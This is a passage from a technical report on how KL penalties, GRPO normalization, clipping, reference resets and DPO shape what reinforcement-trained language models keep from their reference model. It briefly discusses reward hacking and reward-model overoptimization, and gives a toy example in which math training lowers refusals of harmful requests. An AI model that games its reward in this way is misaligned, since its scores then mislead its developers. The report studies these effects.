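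These comparisons don't show that the bias caused the lower accuracy. The same β can constrain the policy by different amounts in the two arrangements, and accuracy fell as β rose in both, so some of the gain may come from an effectively weaker penalty. To explain the difference in accuracy, Shah and colleagues examined the divergence and the randomness of the outputs. The forward KL divergence was lower with k3 in the loss, as expected from its gradient, but this didn't account for the difference.

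Liu and colleagues recommend putting k2 in the loss, which is also correct. Differentiating half the squared log-ratio gives the log-ratio times the gradient of log π(y), the same as for k1 in the reward. In their runs, k2 in the loss kept the policy closer to the reference model than k3 in the loss did, and rewards and response lengths varied less.

A penalty can also help when the samples are out of date. Large runs often generate outputs with a copy of the policy that is several updates old. Shah and colleagues ran such training at β = 0.005 and found that it was stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, but unstable with k1 in the loss, k3 in the reward, or no penalty.

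### Where GRPO settles

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and used to train its reasoning model R1, puts k3 in the loss. It samples a group of outputs for each prompt and turns each reward into an *advantage*:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

If every output in the group has the same reward, all the advantages are zero.

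Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, work out the algorithm's fixed point, the policy that its updates leave unchanged. Let A(y) be the average advantage of output y when the rest of the group comes from the policy. A small increase in the probability of y changes GRPO's objective at the rate

$$A(y) - \beta \left(1 - \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)}\right)$$

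At the fixed point this rate must be the same for every output, or moving probability between outputs would improve the objective. Multiplying by π(y) and summing makes the penalty terms cancel, so the common rate is the policy's average advantage, Ā. Rearranging gives

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{1 - \big(A(y) - \bar{A}\big)/\beta}$$

This is not an exponential tilt. The factor 1/(1 − x) is close to eˣ when x is small, but it becomes infinite as x approaches 1. No output at the fixed point can therefore have an advantage that exceeds the average by β or more. The formula is essentially the f-divergence optimum from earlier in this report, with the forward KL divergence as the penalty. (Vojnovic and Yun call that direction "reverse KL", the opposite of the usage here.)

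Outputs with equal rewards have equal advantages, so their probabilities are multiplied by the same factor and stay in the same ratio. A reward-neutral trait therefore keeps its conditional frequency, as it does under the exact optimum.

Accuracy changes much more. With a reward of 1 or 0 and very large groups, the success rate p at the fixed point satisfies

$$\beta\,(p - p_0) = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

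where p₀ is the reference model's success rate. At β = 0.5, the results are:

| Reference success rate | Exact optimum | GRPO, groups of two | GRPO, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 50% | 80% |
| 40% | 83% | 76% | 93% |
| 90% | 98.5% | 97% | 99.8% |

For very large groups, the success rate at the fixed point is at least 1/(1 + β²) if the reference rate is above zero, however small. Vojnovic and Yun give 0.04 as the default β in TRL, a popular training library. At that value, the success rate is at least 99.8 percent on every prompt the reference model can solve.

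A real training run may never reach the closed-form optimum. If the reference model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, 98 percent of groups of 16 contain no correct answer. The advantages in those groups are all zero, so the reward contributes no gradient to the policy.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

The high success rates come mostly from dividing the reward by its standard deviation σ when computing the advantage. In large groups, this has the same effect as multiplying β by σ. Success rates of 50, 90 and 99 percent give σ values of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, so a nominal β of 0.5 acts like 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05. The penalty therefore weakens as the success rate on a prompt approaches 100 percent, whereas the objective of Matrenok and colleagues strengthens it.

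*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect as a change of objective. When the reward is 1 or 0 and p is the probability of success, the normalized advantage gives the gradient of 2 arcsin √p instead of p, the ordinary objective. The slope of this function is 1/√(p(1 − p)), or 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the reward, so the same increase in p counts for more when success is very common or very rare.

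Normalization can also turn a negligible reward difference into a large one. Suppose a model always answers a certain prompt correctly, 30 percent of its answers are formal, and the reward model gives formal answers an extra 0.01. At β = 0.5, the exact optimum gives formal answers 30.4 percent of the time. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, so the size of the bonus cancels and only the ranking remains. With large groups, its fixed point gives formal answers 90 percent of the time. GRPO still preserves neutral traits when rewards tie exactly, but it barely preserves them when rewards are nearly tied across the whole group.

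A developer can avoid this by subtracting the mean without dividing. Vojnovic and Yun show that this change, combined with a correct estimate of the policy's KL divergence from the reference model, restores the exponential formula.

### What clipping does

GRPO takes another feature, clipping, from an older algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). Generating outputs is slow, so the algorithm may make several updates from one batch. It multiplies each advantage A by ρ, the current probability of the sampled text divided by its probability when the batch was generated, and then uses

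$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big)$$

The clip function replaces ρ with the nearer limit if ρ is outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. If the advantage is positive, raising the text's probability stops improving the objective once ρ reaches 1 + ε, and if the advantage is negative, lowering the probability stops improving it once ρ reaches 1 − ε.

Clipping discourages large moves away from the policy that generated the batch, but it doesn't limit the total distance from the reference model. With ε = 0.2, a rare token's probability could rise by 20 percent in each batch, which would make it about 9,000 times as likely after 50 batches. Clipping also has no effect on the fixed point, where ρ is 1, so Vojnovic and Yun leave it out of their analysis.

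GRPO's penalty is outside the clipped term and usually lacks the factor ρ. Liu and colleagues point out that omitting ρ biases the penalty further once the policy differs from the one that generated the samples.

### Penalties computed one token at a time

Vojnovic and Yun treat each output as a single item, but standard GRPO code computes k3 separately for each token. Yao and colleagues show that this leaves something out. An early token affects which tokens come later, and so affects the later divergence too. For the exact KL penalty, the correct weight on token i is

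$$A - \beta \sum_{j \geq i} \log \frac{\pi(y_j \mid y_{<j})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_j \mid y_{<j})}$$

where y with subscript < j stands for the tokens before position j. A penalty computed token by token in the loss includes the token's own divergence and omits the rest of the sum. This also limits Liu and colleagues' result about k2, because their proof treats a response as one action.

The omission matters for neutral traits because outputs with equal rewards can change in probability by different factors. In the earlier math problem with two approaches, the reference model succeeds less often after "Factor" than after "Substitute". Of its correct solutions, 40 percent begin with "Substitute", and the exact optimum keeps that share. Suppose the penalty is instead computed one step at a time, with everything after the opening treated as a second step. At an effective penalty strength of 0.5,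 the share falls to 35 percent with k3 in the loss and to 33 percent with k2.

It falls because the policy has to change much more after "Factor" than after "Substitute" to reach a high success rate. The exact penalty counts this later divergence against choosing "Factor". The token-by-token loss omits it, so "Factor" becomes more common among correct solutions than it should be. The effect is moderate here, but a long solution contains thousands of such choices.

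Yao and colleagues' remedy, called FRPO, computes the normal GRPO advantage and then subtracts β times the sum of log-ratios from the current token onwards. In principle, training then preserves neutral traits again, because FRPO's objective combines a function of the success rate with an exact KL penalty, and the chain-rule proof covers any such combination.

They trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics and measured how often at least one of 16 attempts succeeded. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the largest model, with 30 billion parameters, solved 45 percent of the problems with FRPO and 22 percent with the usual k3 loss. The 4-billion-parameter model did worse with FRPO, solving 42 percent compared with 51 percent with k3. They didn't test whether FRPO keeps neutral traits closer to their reference frequencies.

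Yao and colleagues also tried subtracting the KL estimate from the reward before GRPO's normalization, and training collapsed for all three models. They attribute this to normalization mixing the penalty with the reward and giving every token in an output the same adjustment. Shah and colleagues' runs with k1 in the reward were stable, but they used RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In GRPO, when every output in a group is correct, the rewards differ only because of the KL estimates, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels β. The penalty then has the same strength however small β is, which may contribute to the collapse.

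### Resetting the reference model

Some developers periodically replace the reference model with the current policy. If each round reaches its exact optimum, T rounds are equivalent to one round with β/T, as both *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) and *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) derive. The effective penalty for moving away from the original model therefore approaches zero as the number of rounds grows. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) treats the choice of reference as a choice of goal, since training with a fixed reference optimizes the penalized objective, while updating the reference every round maximizes reward alone in small steps.

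Resetting the reference model, however many times, doesn't change the relative probabilities of responses with exactly equal rewards, but small differences in reward add up. At β = 0.5, an extra reward of 0.01 for formality hardly changes a 30 percent share of formal responses in one round. After 100 rounds the share is 76 percent, even though β is the same in every round.

Resets have a practical advantage when correct answers are rare, because each new round starts from a policy that succeeds more often. Suppose the reference model solves a problem 0.1 percent of the time. Four rounds at β = 0.5 raise the success rate to 0.7, 5, 29 and then 75 percent. One round at β = 0.125 has the same optimum, but it has to start from samples that almost never contain a correct answer. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* proposes repeated rounds when correct answers are rare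 but possible.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* tested the equivalence between resets and a lower β. The two had similar effects on the reward model's score, but resets led to a significantly higher true reward. The formula for the optimum can't explain that difference, so the paper looks for the cause in what happens during training.

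Updating the reference too quickly can degrade the model's outputs. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, trained an image generator with a reward for legible text. When the reference followed the current model closely, training was faster, but the images degenerated into plain text on flat backgrounds. They recommend a slow-moving reference and a second penalty for moving away from the original model.

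### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids estimating the penalty during training. It solves the formula for the tilted distribution for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Any policy can therefore be read as the optimum for some reward. Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real model, but it is the same for every answer to a prompt and cancels when two answers are compared. In the usual model of human judgments, the probability that a person prefers answer y_w to answer y_l depends only on the difference between their rewards. Substituting the log-ratios for the rewards gives a loss for each pair in which a person preferred y_w:

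$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The loss trains the language model directly on stored pairs, without using a reward model or sampling new outputs.

Zhu and colleagues use the same cancellation with numerical rewards. For a group of images from one prompt, they subtract the group's average from each reward and from each scaled log-ratio, then train the model so that the two results match for each image. Subtracting the average removes the unknown constant because it is the same for every image in the group.

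If raters prefer "Hello" to "Hi" 73 percent of the time, the difference in reward is about 1. At β = 1, DPO trains a model that initially says each half the time to say "Hello" 73 percent of the time, as in the tilted distribution. Comparing these two outputs is enough because they are the only possible ones. In general, the DPO loss has the same optimum as penalized reward training if the preferences follow the assumed preference model, the network can represent the tilted distribution, and the comparisons link every output to every other.

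Real data cover a tiny fraction of the possible answers, and the loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers in each pair. Suppose the reference model gives two answers a probability of 1 percent each, with the remaining 98 percent on other texts. Raters prefer the first answer 73 percent of the time, and β is 0.5. The loss is lowest when the first answer is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as the second. Probabilities of 7.4 and 1 percent satisfy this, but so do 0.74 and 0.1 percent. In the second case, both answers are less likely than before, even the preferred one, and over 99 percent of the probability is on texts that no rater compared.

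Researchers call a fall in the preferred answer's probability *likelihood displacement*. The DPO loss is the same whether the lost probability goes to good answers or to gibberish. Penalized reward training with fresh samples would produce some of the gibberish, and the log-ratio in the penalty would lower its reward. With stored pairs, the probabilities of unsampled texts depend on how the network generalizes from the sampled ones. A neutral trait may keep its reference frequency among the unsampled texts, but the loss doesn't require it.

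The penalty can also disappear for the answers in the data. Most datasets contain one judgment per pair. If an answer appears in a single comparison and loses, the loss keeps falling as the log-ratio of the winning answer's probability to the losing answer's grows, whatever the value of β. The closed-form optimum gives the losing answer a nonzero probability, but this loss approaches its lowest value as that probability approaches zero. In practice, the learning rate and the length of the run then determine how far the policy moves.

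The two methods also differ when the network cannot represent the tilted distribution. Penalized reward training minimizes the policy's KL divergence from the tilted distribution, averaged over the policy's own outputs. DPO fits the policy to the preferences in the dataset, so a kind of answer that appears in many pairs has more influence on the result, even if the policy would hardly ever produce it.

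## Training without a penalty

Since early 2025, many published recipes for reasoning models have set the KL penalty coefficient β to zero. The exponential formula doesn't apply then, and every policy that always answers correctly is equally good. The algorithm's path away from the starting model determines which of these policies a run approaches.

### Recipes that drop the penalty

An early case is *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. *DAPO* trained an open model, Qwen2.5-32B, on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one. It removed the penalty, which the paper argues is unnecessary because a model that learns to write long chains of reasoning can move far from its starting point. The model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from near 0 to 50 percent. The paper also reports the scores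 as its other changes were added one at a time to ordinary GRPO, which scored 30 percent, but removing the penalty was not one of these steps, so the results don't show how much it contributed.

The French company Mistral gives a similar reason and a practical one in *Magistral* (2025). The policy diverges substantially under GRPO even with the penalty, and Mistral doesn't think computing the divergence justifies the resources needed to keep a second copy of the model.

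The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes the opposite problem. After a first stage of training with a k3 loss at β = 0.001, the developers continued from that checkpoint either with the same penalty or with none. With the penalty, the divergence from the original model fell rapidly towards zero in the second stage, and the AIME score stopped improving. The developers set β to zero in every training stage for their released models.

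The optimum can't explain this retreat. At β = 0.001, the formula multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e¹⁰⁰⁰, so the best policy is far from the reference model on any problem that the reference model sometimes gets wrong. A more likely cause is the relative size of the penalty and reward gradients. The penalty acts on every token, but a prompt contributes nothing to the reward gradient when its sampled answers are all correct or all wrong.

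For a small model, the penalty seems to matter little to accuracy. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) reports that training Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics with GRPO and no penalty raised its average accuracy on five tests from 41 to 54 percent, close to the result with the penalty. According to the paper, this suggests that the policy stayed near the base model, but the evidence is weak because two very different policies can be equally accurate.

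Removing the penalty doesn't always work. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), it easily led to training collapse, and a β of only 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. A penalty this small can hardly outweigh a difference in reward, but it still pulls the policy back toward the reference model in directions that don't affect the reward. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) also keeps the penalty, because its developers found it a more stable way to preserve variety than the alternatives they tried. They found, as the Skywork team did, that the penalty came to dominate the loss as training went on, so they periodically reset the reference model.

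By 2026 a zero penalty had become common for models that use tools. Lambert lists GLM-5, whose developers removed the penalty to speed up improvement, and Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3, which have no reference model. His team found that, for agents that work in a computer terminal, a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they chose β = 0. Lambert also argues that verifiable rewards are much harder to over-optimize than learned reward models, which removes one of the original reasons for the penalty.

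Recent recipes without a KL penalty limit how far the policy moves from the version that generated the current samples. The gap between these two versions causes most of the instability in long agent runs. Lambert's team saw instabilities grow in runs of more than 10 turns and saw none in runs of fewer than 5. Like clipping, these limits don't cap the total distance from the starting model.

### Stopping early as a penalty

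Without a penalty, the length of a training run can control how far the model moves from the reference model, as β does in penalized training. With the natural policy gradient algorithm, each run length corresponds exactly to a value of β.

Ordinary gradient ascent changes the parameters in the direction that raises the reward fastest for a given change in the parameters. The natural gradient instead measures the size of a step by how much it changes the output distribution. Suppose the policy has a separate adjustable score for each possible output, and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax, exponentiating and rescaling them. A natural gradient step of size η then multiplies each output's probability by exp(ηr) and rescales. Successive factors multiply, so after total time t, the step size times the number of steps, the policy is

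$$\pi_t(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{t\,r(y)}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_0(y')\, e^{t\,r(y')}}$$

where π₀ is the starting model. This is the tilted distribution with β = 1/t. In continuous time, the log-probability of each output changes at a rate equal to its reward minus the current average reward, which is the equation found earlier for the effect of raising 1/β.

In the math problem that starts at 40 percent accuracy, stopping at t = 2 gives the optimum for β = 0.5, with 83 percent of answers correct. Stopping at t = 5 gives 99 percent. Reward-neutral traits keep their conditional frequencies throughout training. The effects of small differences in reward build up over time, as they do when β falls.

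Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, prove the general version for an agent that makes a sequence of choices in a possibly random environment. At each time t, the natural gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, is at the policy that maximizes

$$R(\pi) - \frac{1}{t}\, D(\pi, \pi_0)$$

R is the discounted reward, in which later rewards count for less. D is the KL divergence between the two policies' action distributions in each state, averaged over the states that π visits. The proof requires finite sets of states and actions, a starting policy that gives every action nonzero probability, and enough exploration to reach every state.

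They also show that, as t grows, the flow converges to the optimal policy with the smallest D from the starting policy, which is the starting policy's projection onto the set of optimal policies. For a single prompt with a reward of 1 or 0, this is the starting model conditioned on being correct, which Dymetman calls the filtered model. So natural gradient training with no penalty in its objective converges to the same policy as penalized training does when the penalty goes to zero.

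Müller and Cayci also prove that the gap between the reward and its maximum shrinks exponentially with t, so early stopping soon ceases to restrain the policy. The standard upper bound on this gap is D/t, where D is the divergence of that endpoint from the starting policy. In the math problem at t = 5, the bound is 0.18, but the actual gap is 0.01.

GRPO's normalization speeds this up further. It changes the objective from the success rate p to 2 arcsin √p, so the natural gradient gives dp/dt = √(p(1 − p)). Starting from 40 percent, p reaches 100 percent at t ≈ 1.8, whereas without normalization it gets ever closer to 100 percent but never reaches it. A normalized run therefore has to stop sooner if stopping early is to act as a penalty.

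Gao, Schulman and Hilton compared a KL penalty with early stopping in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), before reasoning models existed. They used a large reward model in place of human judgment, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and then trained policies on the smaller models' scores. At a given divergence from the initial model, the penalty raised the smaller model's score but didn't measurably improve the large model's score. They concluded that the penalty affected the large model's score much as early stopping did, and warned that this result could be sensitive to their settings. In the idealized case above, the penalty and early stopping give identical policies.

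Recent runs suggest that a very small β also mainly affects the pace of training. In *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with the gap between correct and wrong rewards set to 200, 2,000 or 5,000 times β. At the exact optimum, all three policies would answer practically every solvable problem correctly. In practice, accuracy leveled off earlier with a larger ratio, and the smallest ratio gave the lowest final accuracy. The runs varied the reward scale as well as β, so they don't isolate the effect of the penalty, but they show that a practical run can remain far from its optimum.

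### What plain gradient ascent does to ties

The natural gradient keeps the proportions of equally rewarded outputs because it multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. Plain gradient ascent on the same softmax scores doesn't. An output's score z then changes at the rate

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

where p is the output's probability and r̄ is the average reward. The extra factor of p arises because the policy samples likely outputs more often and so updates their scores more often. For two correct outputs with a reward of 1, the likelier one therefore pulls further ahead, as Sinha and colleagues found:

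$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{p_1}{p_2} = (p_1 - p_2)(1 - \bar r)$$

Suppose the starting model produces one correct output 30 percent of the time, another 10 percent of the time, and a wrong output otherwise. Dividing the two correct outputs' rates of change gives dz₁/dz₂ = p₁/p₂ = exp(z₁ − z₂), and integrating this shows that exp(−z₂) − exp(−z₁) never changes. If the scores start at the logarithms of the probabilities, the constant is 10 − 3.33 ≈ 6.67. Combining it with the fact that the three scores have a constant sum gives the whole path:

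| Wrong | First correct output | Second correct output | Ratio, plain gradient | Ratio, natural gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 10% | 3:1 | 3:1 |
| 30% | 57.5% | 12.5% | 4.6:1 | 3:1 |
| 10% | 80% | 10% | 8:1 | 3:1 |
| 1% | 95% | 4% | 24:1 | 3:1 |
| 0.1% | 98.6% | 1.3% | 74:1 | 3:1 |

The second output becomes more common at first because it takes some of the probability that the wrong output loses. It later becomes less common, even though it is always correct. Its score cannot rise above log 0.15, while the first output's score grows without limit, so the ratio of the first output's probability to the second's also grows without limit.

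Training approaches that limit slowly. Once mistakes are rare, their share is about 1/(2t), and the ratio grows in proportion to √t. Going from 1 percent wrong to 0.1 percent takes about nine times as long as all the training before it. In this example, if groups are large, GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the speed of training but not its path, because it rescales every output's update by the same amount. The ratio is therefore still 24:1 when 1 percent of answers are wrong.

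Sinha and colleagues are therefore right that plain gradient ascent drives the ratio to infinity. The growth would be exponential, as they describe it, only if the advantage stayed constant. The natural gradient is a counterexample to their claim that collapse doesn't depend on the optimization algorithm, since it maximizes the same average reward and leaves the ratio at 3:1.

Sinha and colleagues' remedy, *inverse probability scaling*, divides each reward by the probability of the outcome that earned it, which cancels the extra factor of p. The policy then settles where probabilities are proportional to rewards. In the example, each correct output would end up at 50 percent, so this method doesn't preserve the starting model's proportions either. It also requires an estimate of how often each outcome occurs. They count repeats within the sampled group, which works for short final answers,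 but long texts rarely repeat. On a small grid with four equally good regions, GRPO put most of its probability on one of them, while the scaled version covered all four.

A real language model fits neither calculation exactly. It has no separate score for each complete output, and an update that changes the probability of one text also changes the probabilities of many others. Popular optimizers also rescale the gradient for each weight in a way that differs from both methods.

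### Sampling noise

Both calculations use the average gradient, but training uses a limited number of samples, so chance can decide between tied outputs even if the algorithm favours neither. Suppose a model has two correct outputs and produces 16 correct answers in each round, and training then sets each output's probability to its share of those 16. If the first output starts with a share of 75 percent, its average share over many runs stays at 75 percent. But in any single run the share changes at random, and once it reaches 0 or 100 percent it stays there. Three quarters of runs end with only the first output and one quarter with only the second. The expected variety within a run, measured as the probability that two samples differ, halves about every 11 rounds.

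Population geneticists call this process neutral drift. It could explain why some runs in GX-Chen and colleagues' experiment with the numbers 1 and 2 collapsed onto 2, which started as the less likely answer. The average plain gradient would always favour whichever answer is currently more likely, so noise must have pushed 2 ahead of 1 in those runs.

With a verifiable reward and GRPO, this drift slows as the model improves, because a group of answers that are all correct gives no update. *DAPO* discards such groups, along with groups that are all wrong, and keeps sampling until the batch is full of prompts with mixed results. This makes training more efficient, but it also means every batch continues to move the policy.

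### Clipping and random rewards

Clipping adds its own bias because it restricts increases for rare tokens more than for common ones. *DAPO* gives the example of two tokens with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.9. At the usual ε of 0.2, their upper limits are 0.012 and 1.08. The rare token soon reaches its limit, but the common one never does because no probability can exceed 1. In the paper's runs, the tokens whose increases were clipped had an average probability below 0.2.

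Even if the reward carries no information, clipping can make rare tokens rarer. Suppose chance pushes a rare token's probability to the upper clipping limit in one batch and to the lower limit in the next. The probability is then multiplied by 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, so it falls by 4 percent, and 17 such pairs of batches would halve it. *DAPO* raises the upper limit to 1.28 and keeps the lower one at 0.8, so the product becomes 1.024 and the probability rises slightly. This is only a rough picture, because clipping removes the incentive to pass a limit but does not strictly prevent it. Still, it fits the observation in *DAPO* that the higher limit made outputs more varied.

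In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on rewards assigned at random, regardless of the answer. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of problems, still rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with about 29 for correct rewards. The share of answers in which the model wrote code as part of its reasoning, without running it, also rose from about two thirds to more than 90 percent.

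If rewards are independent of the outputs, the average gradient without clipping is zero. Shao and colleagues attributed the gain to clipping, which they said favours behaviour that is already common, and they reported that the gain disappeared when they removed clipping's effect. This model already often reasoned in code and was more accurate when it did, so making the habit more common also raised its accuracy. Llama and OLMo models, which had no comparable habit, gained little or nothing from random rewards.

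Later work suggests that the gain in accuracy may not reflect better reasoning. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of more than half of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60 percent, which suggests that the problems were in its pretraining data. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which could not have been in that data, correct rewards reliably improved the model's performance, but random rewards did not. Random rewards may therefore have helped the model recall memorized answers.

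The style changed, whichever explanation of the accuracy is right. A random reward favours no trait, so the exact penalized optimum is the reference model itself. A developer who sees a habit spread during training therefore can't conclude from the spread alone that the reward favoured it.

### Why training on the model's own samples stays close

Despite drift and clipping, reward training often changes a model less than supervised training does. Lambert cites a visual navigation experiment in which the directions took a different form in testing than in training. Accuracy on the changed task was 80.8 percent before either kind of training. It rose to 91.8 percent with reward training and fell to 1.3 percent with supervised training.

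Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) proposed a general explanation in *RL's Razor*. They argued that, among the many policies that solve a new task, training on the model's own samples favours those with a small KL divergence from the original. Lambert reports that the divergence measured on the new task predicted how much of its earlier abilities a model had forgotten, with an R² of 0.96. The team also tested whether the advantage came from lowering the probability of wrong answers, which supervised training doesn't do. Doing so made no discernible difference, and the source of the samples accounted for the whole effect.

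This is what we would expect from the formula for the natural gradient. Reward training has few chances to reinforce an output that the starting model rarely produces, because that output is rarely sampled. Supervised training, by contrast, raises the probability of whatever text the developer supplies, however unlikely it was at the start.

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan compare supervised training with training on the model's own samples by treating the model as a mixture of an old behaviour and a new one. If supervised training uses only examples of the new behaviour, the optimal weight on the old one is zero, even when the model already represents both perfectly. Training on the model's own samples keeps the old behaviour, but their proof assumes a target distribution that includes it. A KL penalty provides such a target, but at β = 0 there is no penalty to provide it, so the theorem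 doesn't guarantee that the old behaviour survives.

A policy can also lose much of its variety while staying close to the reference model. In the example with two correct outputs, the closest policy that is always correct keeps the 3:1 ratio and has a divergence of log(1/0.4) ≈ 0.92 nats. A policy that always gives the first output has a divergence of log(1/0.3) ≈ 1.20 nats, and one that always gives the second has a divergence of 2.30 nats. A policy that gives only the most likely correct output is therefore still fairly close to the reference model. So the finding in *RL's Razor* can be true of a run that has eliminated most of the different correct outputs the model used to give.

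### Strategy collapse

In very long runs, the loss of variety can accompany a sudden loss of accuracy. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) trained models from the Qwen and Phi families with GRPO, DAPO, the related algorithm GSPO, and two variants of GRPO, one with a KL penalty and one with a penalty based on Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL. In all these runs, accuracy on the AIME 2026 competition rose for a while and then fell abruptly.

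Their explanation starts from the way in which solutions share weights. Let U be the gradient of a solution's log-probability with respect to the network's weights. An update of size η on solution j, with advantage A, changes the log-probability of solution i by approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi(y_i) \approx \eta\, A_j\; U_i \cdot U_j$$

If the dot product is positive, reinforcing one solution reinforces the other. Huang and colleagues define a *strategy* as a group of solutions that respond to updates in nearly the same way. To test whether these groups were meaningful to a human reader, they had another language model sort correct MATH-500 solutions by method. Pairs of solutions that used the same method were much more strongly coupled than pairs that used different methods.

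They then argue that, under certain conditions on the learning rate and solution length, training on a prompt concentrates nearly all the probability on one strategy. But a model needs a minimum number of usable strategies to answer a varied set of problems, and that minimum grows with its accuracy. They conclude that training eventually leaves the model with too few strategies, and its accuracy drops.

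Concentrating on one method for a single prompt is harmless in itself, because a model that always solves a problem with the same valid method still gets it right. The drop in accuracy must come from shared weights, if reinforcing a method on one problem makes it more common on others where it fails. This also explains why the objective alone could not predict the drop. A policy that loses accuracy on its own training problems earns less reward, so maximizing reward more faithfully would never have produced that result.

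Huang and colleagues also prove that a fixed KL penalty can't prevent concentration on one strategy if that strategy's reward exceeds the others' by enough relative to β. But strategies with exactly equal rewards keep their reference proportions at the KL optimum. When a penalized run collapses onto one of several equally successful strategies, the cause is the training or how the code implements the penalty.

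Their own method gives the model a different suggested approach for each group of solutions and adds a loss term that keeps any one approach from dominating. The method remained stable where the five others collapsed, and outperformed them by up to 13.4 percentage points on Qwen models and 11.5 on Phi models.

Variety of wording may be a poor guide to whether a training run is in danger. Jia and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B a bonus for randomness for only the first 500 steps. Outputs became more varied while the bonus lasted, but accuracy later returned to the level of an ordinary run. They got better results by giving each prompt a fixed total reward to divide among its correct answers, so that an additional success counts for less on problems the model already solves. This raised scores on one competition by up to 12.5 points and often left the outputs less varied than before. The usual measures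 of randomness don't distinguish a model that varies its phrasing of a single method from one that keeps several methods but expresses each in a nearly fixed way.

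## What trained models keep from their pretraining

The exponential formula applies to each prompt separately, but a real network uses the same weights for all of them. A trained model can therefore differ from the formula even if the code computes the penalty exactly and training reaches its optimum.

### Two prompts that share one parameter

Suppose a model has a single adjustable parameter θ and receives two prompts, the earlier math problem and a harmful request. The reference model, which has θ = 0, solves the problem 40 percent of the time and refuses the request 90 percent of the time. Raising θ by 1 adds 1 to the log-odds of a correct solution and subtracts 1 from the log-odds of a refusal, as if θ measured the model's readiness to answer.

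Suppose developers train only on the math problem, with β = 0.5. The optimum is θ = 1/β = 2, and accuracy rises to 83 percent, as the formula predicts. The same change cuts refusals of the harmful request from 90 to 55 percent. The objective doesn't penalize this drop, because the KL penalty averages only over the training prompts, which don't include the harmful request.

Adding the harmful request to the training prompts, with the same reward for every answer to it, helps only partly. The formula now calls for 83 percent accuracy and 90 percent refusals, but no value of θ gives both. On each prompt, the KL divergence grows with θ at the rate θV, where V = p(1 − p) is the variance of the yes-or-no outcome. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

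$$\theta = \frac{1}{\beta} \cdot \frac{V_{\text{math}}}{V_{\text{math}} + V_{\text{harm}}}$$

At β = 0.5 the solution is θ ≈ 1.09, with 66 percent accuracy and 75 percent refusals. Refusals fall by 15 percentage points even though refusing doesn't change the reward here and the penalty is exact and covers this prompt. At β = 0.1 they fall to 39 percent.

A network with billions of weights can treat two prompts far more independently, but training on one still has some effect on the other. In *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, Tomihari (2026) works out how an update on one prompt changes the next-token probabilities on another and splits the effect into two parts. One part depends on the features of the two texts, the lists of numbers from which the network's last layer computes its token probabilities. These features tend to point in similar directions. Cosine similarity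 is 1 for features that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. Across different samples, it averaged 0.61 in one small model and 0.66 in another, and it was never negative.

When the similarity is positive, this part of an update from a rewarded sample raises the sampled token more than any other token, whatever the context. So if a rewarded math solution begins with "Sure", this part also raises "Sure" at the start of unrelated answers. The other part of the update depends on gradients deeper in the network and can have different effects in different contexts, so the net effect on a given prompt is hard to predict.

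### The conditioning hypothesis

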